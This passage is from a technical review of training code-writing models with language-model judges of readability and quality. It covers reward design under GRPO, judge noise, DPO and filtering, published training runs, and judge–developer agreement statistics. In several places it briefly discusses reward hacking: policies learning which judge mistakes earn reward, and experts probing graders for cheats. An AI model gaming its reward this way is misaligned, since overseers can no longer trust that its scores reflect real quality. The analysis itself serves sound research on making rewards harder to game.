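Gates also have drawbacks. If all four rollouts fail, every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the task, whereas a weighted sum could still give a higher reward to the rollout that passed the most tests. If exactly one of the four passes, its advantage is about 1.73 whether its rubric score is 1/7 or 7/7, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. The judge's score therefore affects the update only when at least two rollouts pass.

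Multiplying by g also gives working code with a rubric score of 0 the same reward as code that doesn't work. One alternative is to give a reward of 1 for passing and add the rubric score as a bonus. In the example, B's advantage would then be about +0.05 instead of −0.58. The choice depends on whether the trainer wants to discourage working but clumsy code or leave it roughly as likely as before.

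*Ockhamareto* uses a gate that depends on the group. A suite of generated tests earns a brevity bonus only if no other suite in its group does better on brevity and the number of planted bugs caught, taken together. In *CODESKILL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reusable instructions for coding agents, and rewarded it for a judge's quality score plus any improvement in the agent's test results. A judge also decided whether the agent had followed the instructions, and the improvement counted less if it hadn't. This is close to the reverse of the usual arrangement, because the judge partly controlled how much the tests counted.

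Even with a correctness gate, a response can make up for failing one rubric criterion by satisfying others. FrontierCode prevents this with its blockers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead describes grouping criteria so that a response earns their points only if it satisfies all of them.

### Ties and noisy marks

Four yes/no criteria can produce 16 different sets of marks, but with these weights they produce only eight different scores. A and D have different faults but tie at 6/7, so the update can't reinforce one more than the other. Such ties matter more as a policy improves and most of its rollouts satisfy most of the rubric.

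A judge can give finer marks without a longer rubric if software reads the probabilities the judge assigned to "yes" and "no" and uses the difference between their logarithms as the mark. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared these marks with plain yes/no marks on general text responses whose correct marks were known. The smaller of their two judges ranked 93.5% of pairs correctly with the finer marks and 74.1% with yes/no marks, while the larger ranked 96.9% and 91.0% correctly. Ties counted as errors, which explains part of the gap. Fan and colleagues did not train a model on yes/no marks, so their results don't show how much the lost detail would matter in practice.

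They also showed that a criterion's written weight doesn't determine its real influence. Its effective weight is the written weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average mark for code that satisfies the criterion and its average mark for code that doesn't. Suppose a rubric gives reuse a weight of 3 and naming a weight of 1. If the judge marks reuse as present in 60% of the code that has it and 40% of the code that doesn't, the gap is 0.2 and the effective weight of reuse is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the same judge passes 95% of code with good names and 5% of code with bad names, the effective weight of naming is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so naming influences the reward more than reuse does.

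Rescaling the marks to equalize these gaps usually made Fan and colleagues' rankings worse because it magnified the noise in criteria that the judge handled badly. Limiting extreme marks worked better. When they trained a model on writing tasks, it scored 52.2 out of 100 with limited marks and 45.8 with raw marks, up from 43.3 before training. Both runs used the same judge and rubrics, so the difference came from how the marks were converted into a reward.

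GRPO can also magnify noise. Suppose all four rollouts pass and should score 5/7, but the judge mistakenly gives one of them an extra point for comments. The rewards are now 5/7, 5/7, 5/7 and 6/7. Because the spread is small, the rollout with the extra point gets an advantage of 1.73, higher than either good rollout received in the earlier example. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a related failure with several rewards, in which a gain in one cancels a loss in another and leaves a small spread that amplifies noise. GRPO would amplify a judge's slight preference for longer code in the same way.

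Leaving out the division by the standard deviation avoids this magnification but can cause other problems. When Liu and colleagues left it out while training a model to use software tools, the model never learned the required output format. Another option is to choose tasks on which rollouts' scores vary more. *PrismaCoder* (Sun, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to write code for charts and web pages, scored five attempts at each candidate task before reinforcement learning and kept the quarter of tasks with the most variable scores. This removes tasks that every attempt passes or fails, but it may also favour tasks on which the judge is erratic, because noise in its scores adds to the variance.

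### Repeated calls and their cost

The same judge can mark the same code differently on different calls. Averaging several calls reduces this variation, roughly in proportion to the square root of their number if the errors are independent. Suppose the judge wrongly credits B with reuse in 30% of calls. With one call per criterion, B gets a positive advantage 30% of the time. Averaging many calls would put B's score near 2.9/7 and its advantage near −0.33, which is weaker than it should be but still negative. If the judge makes the mistake in 90% of calls, averaging gives B an advantage of about +0.21 almost every time. In this example, averaging helps only if the judge is wrong in fewer than two-thirds of calls.

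*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) had the judge give 25 scores between 0 and 100 for each checklist item and used their average in the training data. Judging became the slowest part of the process, and the researchers found that using fewer scores would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

Scoring 16 rollouts on four criteria takes 64 calls per task if each criterion has its own call, and 1,600 if each call is made 25 times. Putting the whole rubric into one call reduces these totals to 16 and 400. Running the tests first saves more calls, because the gate makes it unnecessary to judge code that has failed. Prompting the judge to write an explanation before its score improves accuracy, according to Wolfe, but also lengthens every call.

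A simple judge is affordable. At Scale's price of a third of a cent per patch, judging 16 rollouts for each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $53, or about $1,300 with 25 repetitions. Time may be the tighter limit, because an update typically has to wait for the slowest judgment in the batch. Robeyns's analyzer, by comparison, took less than a second per rollout. Harbor also records a timeout as a zero, so GRPO could treat good code as the worst in its group.

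### Using the scores without reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, the judge has to score new code throughout training. Two simpler methods can do all the judging beforehand.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same task, one marked better than the other. For each pair, training reduces the loss

L = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

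Here y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ is the worse one, π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model assigns to it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. The judge's scores only determine which answer is treated as better, so the size of the gap between the scores has no effect.

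This makes DPO less sensitive to some mistakes. In the example, A scores 6/7 and B scores 2/7, so A is the preferred answer in the pair. If the judge wrongly credits B with reuse, B's score rises to 5/7, but A is still preferred and the pair stays the same. A larger mistake could reverse the pair. Under GRPO, the same mistake about reuse caused training to encourage B instead of discouraging it.

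The checklist researchers used their averaged scores this way, generating two answers to each instruction and keeping the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item. This discards pairs that the judge can barely separate, but it also favours pairs whose gap the judge has exaggerated by mistake. On InFoBench, a test of instruction following, the trained model satisfied 84.1% of requirements, up from 78.1%, while a model trained with the same judge but no checklist satisfied 76.1%. InFoBench scores individual requirements, which may favour a model trained on checklists. The training instructions also came from general conversations rather than from programming in particular.

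A simpler method is filtering, in which the judge scores a collection of examples, software discards those below a threshold, and ordinary supervised training teaches the model to imitate the rest. In the example, a threshold of 0.8 would keep A and D and discard B, even if mistaken credit raised B's score to 0.71. With a threshold of 0.7, that mistake would let B through, and the model would learn to imitate B as closely as A. Sun and colleagues used the same rubrics to filter examples and later to provide rewards. They discarded low-scoring code and had a model rewrite middling code, using the failed criteria as feedback.

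Yao and colleagues provide a rough comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning on code. They trained some models to imitate reference solutions written to be maintainable or secure. On the Python problems, the 7-billion-parameter version satisfied both the tests and the analyzer 46.6% of the time, compared with 62.0% after reinforcement learning. On one security benchmark, however, their smallest model scored 45.7% with imitation and 39.6% with reinforcement learning. Neither method used a language-model judge.

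The advantage of online training is that the judge scores the policy's current mistakes, including any that appeared during training. With DPO or filtering, however, a person can read a sample of the judge's decisions before the model learns from them. Online training produces new code after every update, often of a kind nobody has checked the judge on, and the policy has many chances to learn which mistakes the judge rewards.

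## Training runs that have used judges of code quality

Only a few published projects have trained a code-writing model on a language model's judgements of its work. In some, the judge read finished programs, and in one it read single commands typed by an agent. All of them involved both code and training, so they are more direct evidence than tests of judges on fixed examples. Their weakness is that most of the researchers checked their results with the same judge, another language model, or tests that don't measure readability.

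### An early run and a second opinion

Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024), in *CodeUltraFeedback*, assembled 10,000 programming instructions and assigned 2,000 to each of five preferences: instruction following, explanation, complexity and efficiency, readability, and coding style. Four models drawn at random from a pool of 14 answered each instruction. GPT-3.5-Turbo then read the four answers together, rated each from 1 to 5 on the assigned preference, and explained its ratings. No step in the procedure ran the code, so a readable program with a bug could get the top rating.

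Readability in this rubric depended mostly on comments. The judge had to consider whether the comments and documentation were clear, succinct and relevant, and whether people of varying technical backgrounds could follow the code. A score of 5 required comprehensive documentation. In one example, the task was a ternary search with each critical stage illustrated. The judge described one answer's code as clear but gave it a 2 because its comments were minimal. Another answer got a 5, largely for comments that explained every stage. Such comments may suit a learner who has asked for an explanation, but a maintainer reviewing a patch might want many of them removed.

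Weyssow and colleagues first trained the policy, CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, to imitate about 100,000 answers written by GPT-4. They then trained it with DPO on 9,500 pairs, each containing the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers to one instruction. They set aside 500 instructions for evaluation and had a judge score each model's answers from 1 to 10 against a reference answer. The table shows the average score over all five preferences, with GPT-4-Turbo's answers as the references in both columns.

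| Training | Score from GPT-3.5-Turbo | Score from GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.46 | 4.72 |
| Imitation | 5.83 | 5.84 |
| DPO | 6.79 | 5.08 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 7.08 | 5.85 |

DPO raised the imitation-trained model's score by 1.25 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, which had also labelled the training pairs, but by only 0.01 with GPT-4-Turbo. DPO on its own raised the GPT-4-Turbo score by 0.36 points, about a quarter of the gain under GPT-3.5-Turbo. Most of what the model learned from the preference pairs seems to have been specific to the judge that labelled them.

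GPT-4-Turbo may also be a biased judge. It credited imitation with three times the gain that GPT-3.5-Turbo did, and because the imitated answers came from GPT-4, it may have favored the style of its own model family. When two of the paper's authors rated a small sample by hand, their readability ratings were closer to GPT-3.5-Turbo's than to GPT-4-Turbo's, although the comparison counted scores up to two points apart as agreement. The measured gain therefore depends heavily on the judge, but the experiment doesn't establish which judge was right.

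Weyssow and colleagues also report that the tuned model solved substantially more problems in HumanEval and HumanEval+, two sets of short Python tasks scored by tests. So training on the judge's preferences did not make the model worse at writing working code, at least on short tasks. The tests are independent of both judges but don't measure readability.

### What Cognition disclosed about SWE-1.5

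Cognition's SWE-1.5 is the clearest case of a commercial model trained with quality rubrics, but also the least documented. It is a coding agent with hundreds of billions of parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on top of an open-source model. Teo, Jha and colleagues announced it in October 2025 in *Introducing SWE-1.5*. They argued that rewards based only on tests produce "AI slop", meaning verbose code with too many try-catch blocks and similar bad habits.

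Cognition's training tasks had three kinds of grader. Unit and integration tests checked correctness, rubrics covered code quality and the approach taken, and an agent using a web browser tried out finished product features. Many tasks used all three. Senior engineers and open-source maintainers helped design the tasks, and human experts looked for ways to cheat the graders, which Cognition calls reward hardening.

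The announcement contains no rubric text or weights, and Teo and colleagues do not say what applied the rubrics. A language model probably did, because people could not have scored every rollout in a training run that used thousands of processors. Teo and colleagues also do not explain how they combined the three grades into one reward, so it is unclear whether a program that failed its tests could still earn points for quality.

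SWE-1.5 generated up to 950 tokens per second and came close to the best models of the time on SWE-Bench Pro, which scores patches with tests. Cognition published no measurement of code quality and no comparison with a model trained without the rubrics. It described the training as relatively small in scale and expected "much stronger effects" on qualities such as code quality in later models, which suggests that the effect in SWE-1.5 was modest. The announcement covers only the company's first attempt at this kind of training, and Cognition previewed a later model, SWE-1.6, in March 2026.

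### Scoring how an agent works

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, includes its full rubric, which covers how the agent works rather than the finished code. The group wanted to correct habits that tests cannot detect because the agent recovers from them. An agent may open a file that doesn't exist, repeat a failed edit, or search aimlessly and still produce a patch that passes the tests.

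They call their judge a generative reward model. In practice it was a prompted judge, a ByteDance reasoning model called seed-1.6-thinking. It scored each possible next action from 0 to 4 on four equally weighted criteria:

- Workflow: whether the action advances a seven-step routine that includes running the existing tests, reproducing the bug with a script, and testing again after the fix.
- Information gain: how much the action is likely to reveal about the cause or the solution.
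- Strategic value: whether it uses what the agent has already learned to narrow down the problem.
- Error control: whether it avoids syntax mistakes, repeated failures and irrelevant steps.

All four criteria assess the agent's process, and none covers names, duplication or structure in the resulting patch. A better process could still improve the code indirectly. For example, an agent that reads the relevant files first is more likely to find an existing helper, such as the one that the agent in METR's string-slicing example did not use. But the judge's scores do not depend on whether the code improves.

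The researchers used the judge's scores to select training examples, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. At each step, the policy, a 36-billion-parameter model, proposed three or five actions. The judge received these along with the task, the history so far and the correct patch, but not the results of running the actions. Software executed the highest-scoring action and discarded the others. When an attempt ended, the tests ran as a correctness gate, and the researchers kept only attempts that passed. They then trained the policy to imitate 500 of these attempts. In a second version, the judge compared pairs of longer segments that included the results of each command.

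On SWE-bench Verified, the policy solved 28.0% of problems before this training. Imitating attempts selected by tests alone raised this to 36.6%. Adding the judge raised it to 39.3% with three candidate actions per step and 42.6% with five, while the segment version reached 40.2% and 40.5% in its two settings. With 500 problems, each figure has a sampling error of about 2.2 points, so only the five-candidate setting shows a gain over tests alone that is clearly larger than the noise.

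That gain is hard to credit to the rubric, because the judge could also see the correct patch. The patch shows which files matter, so the judge's scores could steer the agent towards them. Huang and colleagues give this as one reason why the trained agent needed fewer steps. They did not report a run with the same judge and patch but no rubric, which would have separated the two explanations.

They also counted specific behaviours in the trained agents. With five candidates, 87.8% of attempts ran tests, compared with 81.7% for the agent trained without the judge, and the share of attempts containing an avoidable error fell from 32.7% to 27.8%. Simple text matching identified the test runs, so those counts did not depend on the judge. However, the rubric had explicitly told the judge to favour running tests. The counts show that an agent can learn a habit from a judge's selections, but not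 whether its patches became any easier to maintain.

The judge did not have to be better at programming than the policy. In a further experiment, the policy initially scored 48.0% on the benchmark, while the judge scored 43% when run as an agent. Training on attempts selected by the judge still raised the policy's score to 50.6%, while training on attempts selected by tests left it at 46.8%. These differences are close to the sampling error, and the judge was again given the correct patch, which a judge of readability would rarely have.

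### Code checks for charts and web pages

Sun and colleagues used scores from their rubric for PrismaCoder as a reward in reinforcement learning. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored one set of criteria from the source code and another from the rendered chart or page. Code that failed to run or render got a reward of 0.

The code criteria checked whether the required content was present. For one web page, they included a teal background on three product blocks, a centred heading and the copyright statement in the footer. A shared criterion required the page to keep its styling in the same file and avoid outside dependencies. This suits a task scored from a single file, but a developer maintaining a large site would usually want style sheets shared across pages. The criteria did not cover whether another person could understand or change the code.

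The teal page shows that a page could get a perfect code score and still render badly. It passed all five code checks, for a score of 1.0, but its footer lay across the middle of the page and cut off a button, and it scored 0.18 on the visual criteria. The judge also gave it an overall score of 78 out of 100. For tasks that reproduce an interface, Sun and colleagues weighted the code, visual and overall scores at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the page would have earned a reward of about 0.53. For charts, they weighted the code and visual scores equally and used no overall score.

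In ChartMimic, a model has to write code that reproduces a chart, and software compares the text, layout, chart type and colours with the original. The 9-billion-parameter model's score on this comparison rose from 58.4 to 81.6. The score is independent of the judge, but the gain reflects supervised training on two million examples as well as reinforcement learning.

A separate experiment with Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, helps isolate the effect of the second stage. The researchers tested its HTML output before and after reinforcement learning, using two OpenAI models as judges instead of the Gemini model that had supplied the reward.

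| Judge used for testing | Appearance, before | Appearance, after | Task fulfilment, before | Task fulfilment, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6 | 64.5 | 76.2 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.0 | 64.6 | 77.8 | 75.4 |

Both judges' scores for appearance clearly improved, so it is unlikely that the policy had only learned to produce pages that Gemini scores highly. Their scores differed on whether the pages followed the instructions. As with CodeUltraFeedback, part of the conclusion depended on the choice of judge, though here the main gain appeared with both.

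PrismaCoder did less well on two other measures, which compared its web-page code with a reference solution. Its HTML structure matched the original pages about half as closely as two older open models' did. When it edited a page, the lines it changed overlapped less with the reference edit than GPT-4o's did. Neither result shows that the code is poor, since a good page can have a different structure from the original. Sun and colleagues attribute the first result to training on rewritten pages instead of the originals. They did not measure readability.

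They also did not report a run without the code criteria, so the contribution of that half of the rubric is unknown. The nearest comparison is a smaller experiment on Python charts, where training with rewards from the full rubric led to a ChartMimic score 6.91 points higher than training with rewards from a single overall judgement. A complete comparison was too expensive. One full round of training took about 808,000 requests to the judge, or two per attempt. At their stated prices of $0.01 for a chart and $0.04 for a web page, a round would cost very roughly $4,000 to $16,000.

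### A readability checklist as a reward

The run closest to the idea of a readability judge comes from music. *Decomposer* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to turn MIDI files, which list the notes of a piece one by one, into programs in Strudel, a language for writing music as patterns. A program that plays back every note correctly can still be useless to a musician if it is just a long list of notes. The gap between correct output and readable code is therefore wider here than in most programming.

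A language-model judge read each program and answered 12 yes/no questions. Some were about general readability, such as formatting and structure, and others were about the use of Strudel, such as whether the program used chord symbols and pattern operators in place of individual pitches. The share of "yes" answers was the readability reward. Software computed a second reward by playing the program and checking how many notes matched the original in pitch, timing and instrument. A program that failed to run received a penalty on both rewards.

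Kim and colleagues combined the rewards for readability and for playing the right notes using Liu and colleagues' variant of GRPO, with readability given half the weight. A program could therefore earn the readability reward without playing the right notes. When they removed the readability reward, the policy matched the notes better but tended to write verbose programs close to note-by-note lists. As they increased its weight, the programs became more abstract and less accurate. The run without the readability reward served as a control, which the other projects lacked, and the comparison shows that a judge's reward can change how a model writes.

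It is less certain whether the programs became more readable. After training, the researchers applied the same 12 questions again and also had a language model rank the programs from eight methods, with 1 as the best. The table gives the results for synthetic pieces, on which the models had also done their supervised training, and for real MIDI files.

| Method | Questions satisfied, synthetic | Average rank, synthetic | Questions satisfied, real | Average rank, real |
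|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note-by-note converter | 5% | 7.89 | 9% | 7.62 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 39% | 2.76 | 29% | 4.27 |
| 4B model, supervised training only | 58% | 4.76 | 55% | 4.01 |
| 4B model, with reinforcement learning | 73% | 3.65 | 70% | 3.13 |
| 8B model, supervised training only | 58% | 4.96 | 54% | 4.01 |
| 8B model, with reinforcement learning | 74% | 3.83 | 61% | 4.12 |

In three of the four comparisons, reinforcement learning improved both the checklist score and the rank. The exception is the 8-billion-parameter model on real music. Its checklist score rose by seven points, which is less than one extra question out of 12, while its rank became slightly worse. Before reinforcement learning, that model reproduced hardly any of the real music, with a note-matching score of 0.10 out of 1, and afterwards it scored 0.60. The rank may have worsened because programs that capture more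 of a piece are harder to keep tidy.

On the synthetic pieces, GPT-5.5 satisfied only 39% of the checklist questions but had the best average rank of all eight methods. The trained 8-billion-parameter model satisfied nearly twice as many, yet its average rank was a full place lower. Both measures rate the note-by-note converter as terrible, but they differ on which of the better programs is easiest to read. This difference was already present after supervised training, so it doesn't by itself show that the policy had learned to exploit the judge. It could equally mean that the checklist rewards a particular style of Strudel.

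Kim and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that a fixed checklist can favour constructions that don't suit the material, such as harmonic features in music that is mostly percussion. Rewarding chord symbols could train a model to look for chords in a drum part. Writing criteria for each piece could avoid that.

### The missing combination

The best measurement of readability comes from a run without a language-model judge. Robeyns trained one model with a reward from a library of code-quality metrics, and a second with the same method but no quality reward. Expert annotators compared answers from the two models, without knowing which was which, and picked the answer with better code quality. Their choices confirmed the improvement that the metrics had shown. The same procedure would work for a policy trained on a judge's scores.

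| Run | What the scores covered | How they entered training | How the researchers measured readability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weyssow and colleagues | Five preferences, including readability and style | Choosing pairs for DPO | The training judge and one other model |
| Teo and colleagues | Code quality and approach | One of three graders in reinforcement learning | No published measure |
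| Huang and colleagues | The agent's working method | Selecting steps to imitate | No measure |
| Sun and colleagues | Required content in the code, and its appearance when rendered | Filtering data, then a reward | No measure |
| Kim and colleagues | Readability of music programs | A reward, added to one for accuracy | The same checklist and a ranking by a language model |
| Robeyns | Software metrics, with no language-model judge | A reward, added to one for tests | The same metrics and blinded experts |

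Kadam reviewed the wider literature on improving generated code up to October 2026 and found that only 70 of 628 studies measured any dimension of quality other than the one they were trying to improve. If a model trained for readability had started writing slower or less secure code, most of the 628 would not have detected the change. Kadam recommends that researchers report gains on measures independent of the signal their technique used, as Robeyns did with the annotators.

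*Themis* (2026) introduced a family of code reward models that score readability separately, along with a benchmark that covers eight programming languages and treats readability and maintainability as one of five criteria. Some of the benchmark's preferences come from GitHub commits, where the researchers inferred that the developer preferred the new version to the old one. A reward model that does well on such a benchmark can recognize past improvements in finished code, but this is a poor guide to how the model will behave once a policy is training against it, as *SWE-RM* found for correctness.

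None of the projects with a language-model judge reported a blinded comparison by developers. Computing power does not explain this, since Weyssow and colleagues trained their model on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and Kim and colleagues saw clear changes in a model with 4 billion parameters. Paying developers to compare the results is probably the larger expense. Companies that train commercial models may well have made such comparisons privately, since they employ many people who read their agents' code every day, but the SWE-1.5 announcement does not report any.

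## How far judges agree with expert developers

Researchers test whether a judge ranks code as experts would by having developers and the judge score the same code, then comparing the scores. Published results range from no agreement to roughly the level of agreement between two engineers. These results all come from fixed pieces of code, so they measure agreement before any policy has trained against the judge.

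### What the statistics measure

Suppose a developer gives four functions readability scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge scores each function one point higher than the developer but ranks them in the same order. Some statistics would count this as perfect agreement and others would not.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Pearson's version uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses only their order. Both equal 1 here because a constant difference doesn't affect either.

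Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters give the same score, after discounting the matches that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned the same mix of scores at random. The correction can be large. If two developers each call 85% of functions readable, they would agree on 74.5% of them by chance, so an actual agreement of 80% gives a kappa of only 0.22.

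On a scale with several points, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats a near miss as less serious than a wide one. The quadratic version is

κ_w = 1 − (mean squared difference between the paired scores) / (mean squared difference if the scores were paired at random).

For the four functions, the observed disagreement is 1 and the disagreement expected by chance is 3.5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.5, or about 0.71. The judge's higher scores lower kappa but leave the correlation at 1.

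Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the same piece of code as the developer. Guessing gives 50%, and the generous judge scores 100%. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of r corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of ½ + arcsin(r)/π. The judge therefore agrees with the developer on 58% of pairs at a correlation of 0.25, and on 67% at a correlation of 0.5.

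GRPO subtracts the group's average from every reward, so a judge that scores all code one point too high doesn't change the update. A generous judge would do more damage in a filter that keeps all code above a fixed score, because more bad code would get through.

### Developers also disagree with each other

Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, asked 390 Java programmers to rate a set of 120 runnable programs that ChatGPT had written, each at most 50 lines long. Each participant rated about seven programs on 12 aspects, such as naming and nesting, and answered yes or no to whether each program was readable.

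The raters hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works when each rater sees only some of the items, was 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose only a little with experience, from an alpha of 0.04 among beginners to 0.10 among intermediate programmers and 0.16 among advanced ones.

The mix of programs may partly explain the low chance-corrected agreement. A majority of raters called 93 programs readable and 16 unreadable, and the other 11 had no clear majority. When most programs deserve the same label, raters often match by chance, so a chance-corrected statistic can be low even if they usually give the same answer.

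A second survey from the same group found much more consistency. In *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability*, Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues (2024) had ten Java developers at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, rate 30 AI-written programs on five-point scales, this time with everyone rating the same programs. The intraclass correlation for readability was 0.78, meaning that most of the variation in scores came from differences between the programs rather than between the raters. The researchers suggest that the developers agreed because they had worked on a shared codebase. They also suspect that gaps in the earlier data had lowered alpha.

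The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because an intraclass correlation can describe the reliability of either a single rater or the average of all raters. If 0.78 applies to the average of ten developers, the ratings of any two would correlate at only about 0.26, not far above the earlier result. If it applies to a single developer, a shared background greatly increases agreement.

The JetBrains developers agreed more about nesting (0.80) and length (0.78), both of which a script can measure, than about naming (0.67) and whether the code used familiar patterns (0.53). Naming was also one of the aspects most closely tied to overall readability, and judging it is one of the main reasons to use a language model.

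Human ratings are inconsistent too. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* found that up to a third of the evaluations in existing readability datasets were self-contradictory. *Multilingual Code Evaluation with LLM as a Judge* (2026) attributes much of the conflict between human ratings to ambiguous guidelines. Guidelines can't explain all of it, though, because the maintainers in METR's study knew their projects' standards and still accepted only 68% of the patches those projects had already merged.

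This disagreement limits how well any judge can do in a test. Suppose each developer's score combines a view that all developers share with a personal error, and two developers correlate at r. A judge that returned the shared view exactly would correlate with one developer at only √r. With the average of n developers, the limit rises to

√(n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)).

If two developers' ratings correlate at 0.14, the limit on a judge's correlation is 0.37 with one developer and 0.79 with the average of ten. A judge that scores 0.35 is therefore close to the limit if one developer rated each item, but below half of it if ten did. Averaging also has a drawback, because if half the developers want more comments and half want fewer, their average describes a standard that none of them holds.

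### Ten models against older ratings

*Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of readability judges. Its benchmark, CoReEval, contains 656 code snippets from three existing datasets, with human ratings from 1 to 5. The raters included 120 computer science students in one dataset, nine in another and more than 5,000 participants in the third. The snippets average about 5 lines in the first dataset and 22 in the others.

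Ten language models scored each piece of code from 0 to 20. Four were large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, and six had between 4 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers varied the prompt, the seniority the model was told to assume and the randomness of its output, and ran every setting three times, producing more than 1.4 million scores. For Java, they also compared the human ratings with a static readability model, which predicts readability from measurable features of the code without using a language model.

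| Language | Pieces of code | Language models, Pearson | Language models, Spearman | Static model, Pearson | Static model, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 421 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Python | 118 | 0.02 | 0.00 | – | – |
| CUDA (code for graphics processors) | 117 | 0.00 | −0.01 | – | – |

The Java result means the language models would have ordered about 58% of pairs the same way the human raters did. In the other two languages, the models did no better than guessing.

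The comparison with the static model is unfair to the language models because, as Sergeyuk and colleagues explain, the static model's creators had fitted it to the same three datasets. Its result of 0.31 is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on new code. But its predictions for the ChatGPT programs, which it had not seen, correlated with the majority vote at 0.325, so it seems to have learned something that applies beyond those datasets.

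Noise in the human ratings doesn't fully explain the zeros in Python and CUDA. All the Python and CUDA code came from a dataset by Jonathan Dorn. His statistical model, which used seven features, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the human ratings in that dataset, so the ratings must contain some pattern that the language models missed. However, Dorn's model correlated at −0.04 with the majority vote on the ChatGPT programs, so good agreement on one collection of code doesn't guarantee any on another.

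The judges in CoReEval were more lenient than the human raters, rating 65% of the code as readable compared with the humans' 44%. The gap was widest for CUDA, at 49% against 16%. Larger models tended to be less lenient and more accurate. On the five-point scale, the four large models had average errors of 0.56 to 0.71 points, and the six small ones had average errors of 0.72 to 0.86. However, the human ratings cluster near the middle of the scale, so even a judge that gave everything a 3 might have a low average error.

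CoReEval also tested whether criteria help. One set of prompts mentioned general qualities such as naming and indentation. Another listed six criteria drawn from studies of developers. For ordinary code, these were the six aspects on which the JetBrains developers had agreed most, and they did not include naming.

The criteria changed the judges' explanations but did not bring their scores closer to the human scores overall. In ordinary Java code, the share of explanations that mentioned nesting rose from 12% to 85%. The average error across all the code went from 0.98 to 1.00. It fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for Java unit tests, which follow stricter conventions, but rose from 0.97 to 1.01 for other Java code. The ten models' scores for the same piece of code also spread further apart.

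### A newer judge and a handful of engineers

Kadam cites CoReEval's correlations as a reason for caution, but found much higher agreement with a current model. Kadam's main judge, Claude Opus 5.5, rated readability and maintainability from 1 to 5, with a control for length. To check it, Kadam rated 440 outputs by hand, using a rubric that described what each score meant. A second engineer rated 383 of the same outputs, and three more rated 114. All the human raters also used a scale from 1 to 5. Neither Kadam nor the second engineer could see which model or technique had produced the code, or its scores on any automated measure.

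| Comparison | Outputs | Weighted kappa | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadam and Opus 5.5 | 440 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Kadam and the second engineer | 383 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| The average of those two people and Opus 5.5 | 383 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| The three other engineers and the average of the first two | 114 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| The three other engineers and Opus 5.5 | 114 | – | 0.67 |

The judge's higher score (0.70 versus 0.63) doesn't show that it beat a human, because it was compared with the average of two people's ratings, and averaging removes some of their individual errors. The three additional engineers provide a fairer comparison. On this code, they agreed with the judge, Opus 5.5, about as well (0.67) as they agreed with the first two raters' average (0.62).

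Adding the second engineer's scores lowered the agreement with the judge from 0.79 to 0.72, which suggests that this engineer agreed with the judge much less than Kadam did. If the two people's scores had the same spread, and the 383 outputs resembled the full 440, the second engineer's correlation with the judge would be about 0.52. The correlation for people other than the study's author may therefore be between 0.5 and 0.7.

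Kadam's ratings correlated even more strongly with an analyzer's count of maintainability problems (Spearman −0.81) than with the judge's scores. Kadam takes this as evidence that the automated measures track human judgement. It could also mean that Kadam rates code on much the same things a linter checks. In that case, agreement with Kadam would be a poor test of whether a judge detects problems that a linter can't.

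Opus 5.5 had also written some of the code it was judging, so Kadam added a judge from another company, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The two judges' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.72, and GPT-6.1 Sol's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.74. If the judges shared strong quirks, they should have agreed with each other more closely than with people, but they did not. This check can't reveal quirks that the human raters also shared.

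The study is a preprint by one author, and all the other raters were the author's colleagues at Cerby, the company that funded the work. Most of the benchmarks consist of single Python functions, so the code usually had no surrounding project to fit into and no existing helpers to reuse. The quality measures also covered programs that failed their tests, so some of the agreement may come from everyone giving low scores to visibly broken code. A correctness gate would remove such code before the judge saw it.

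### Why the results differ so much

The correlations of 0.02 and 0.72 are far apart, possibly because the two studies differ in almost every respect.

The most obvious difference is the age of the judges. CoReEval's best models date from 2024, and most of the ten it tested were small even by that year's standards. Newer models are much better at writing code and very likely better at reading it too. CoReEval's results support this, since all four large models had smaller average errors than any of the small ones, though GPT-4o's lead over the best small models was only 0.01 points.

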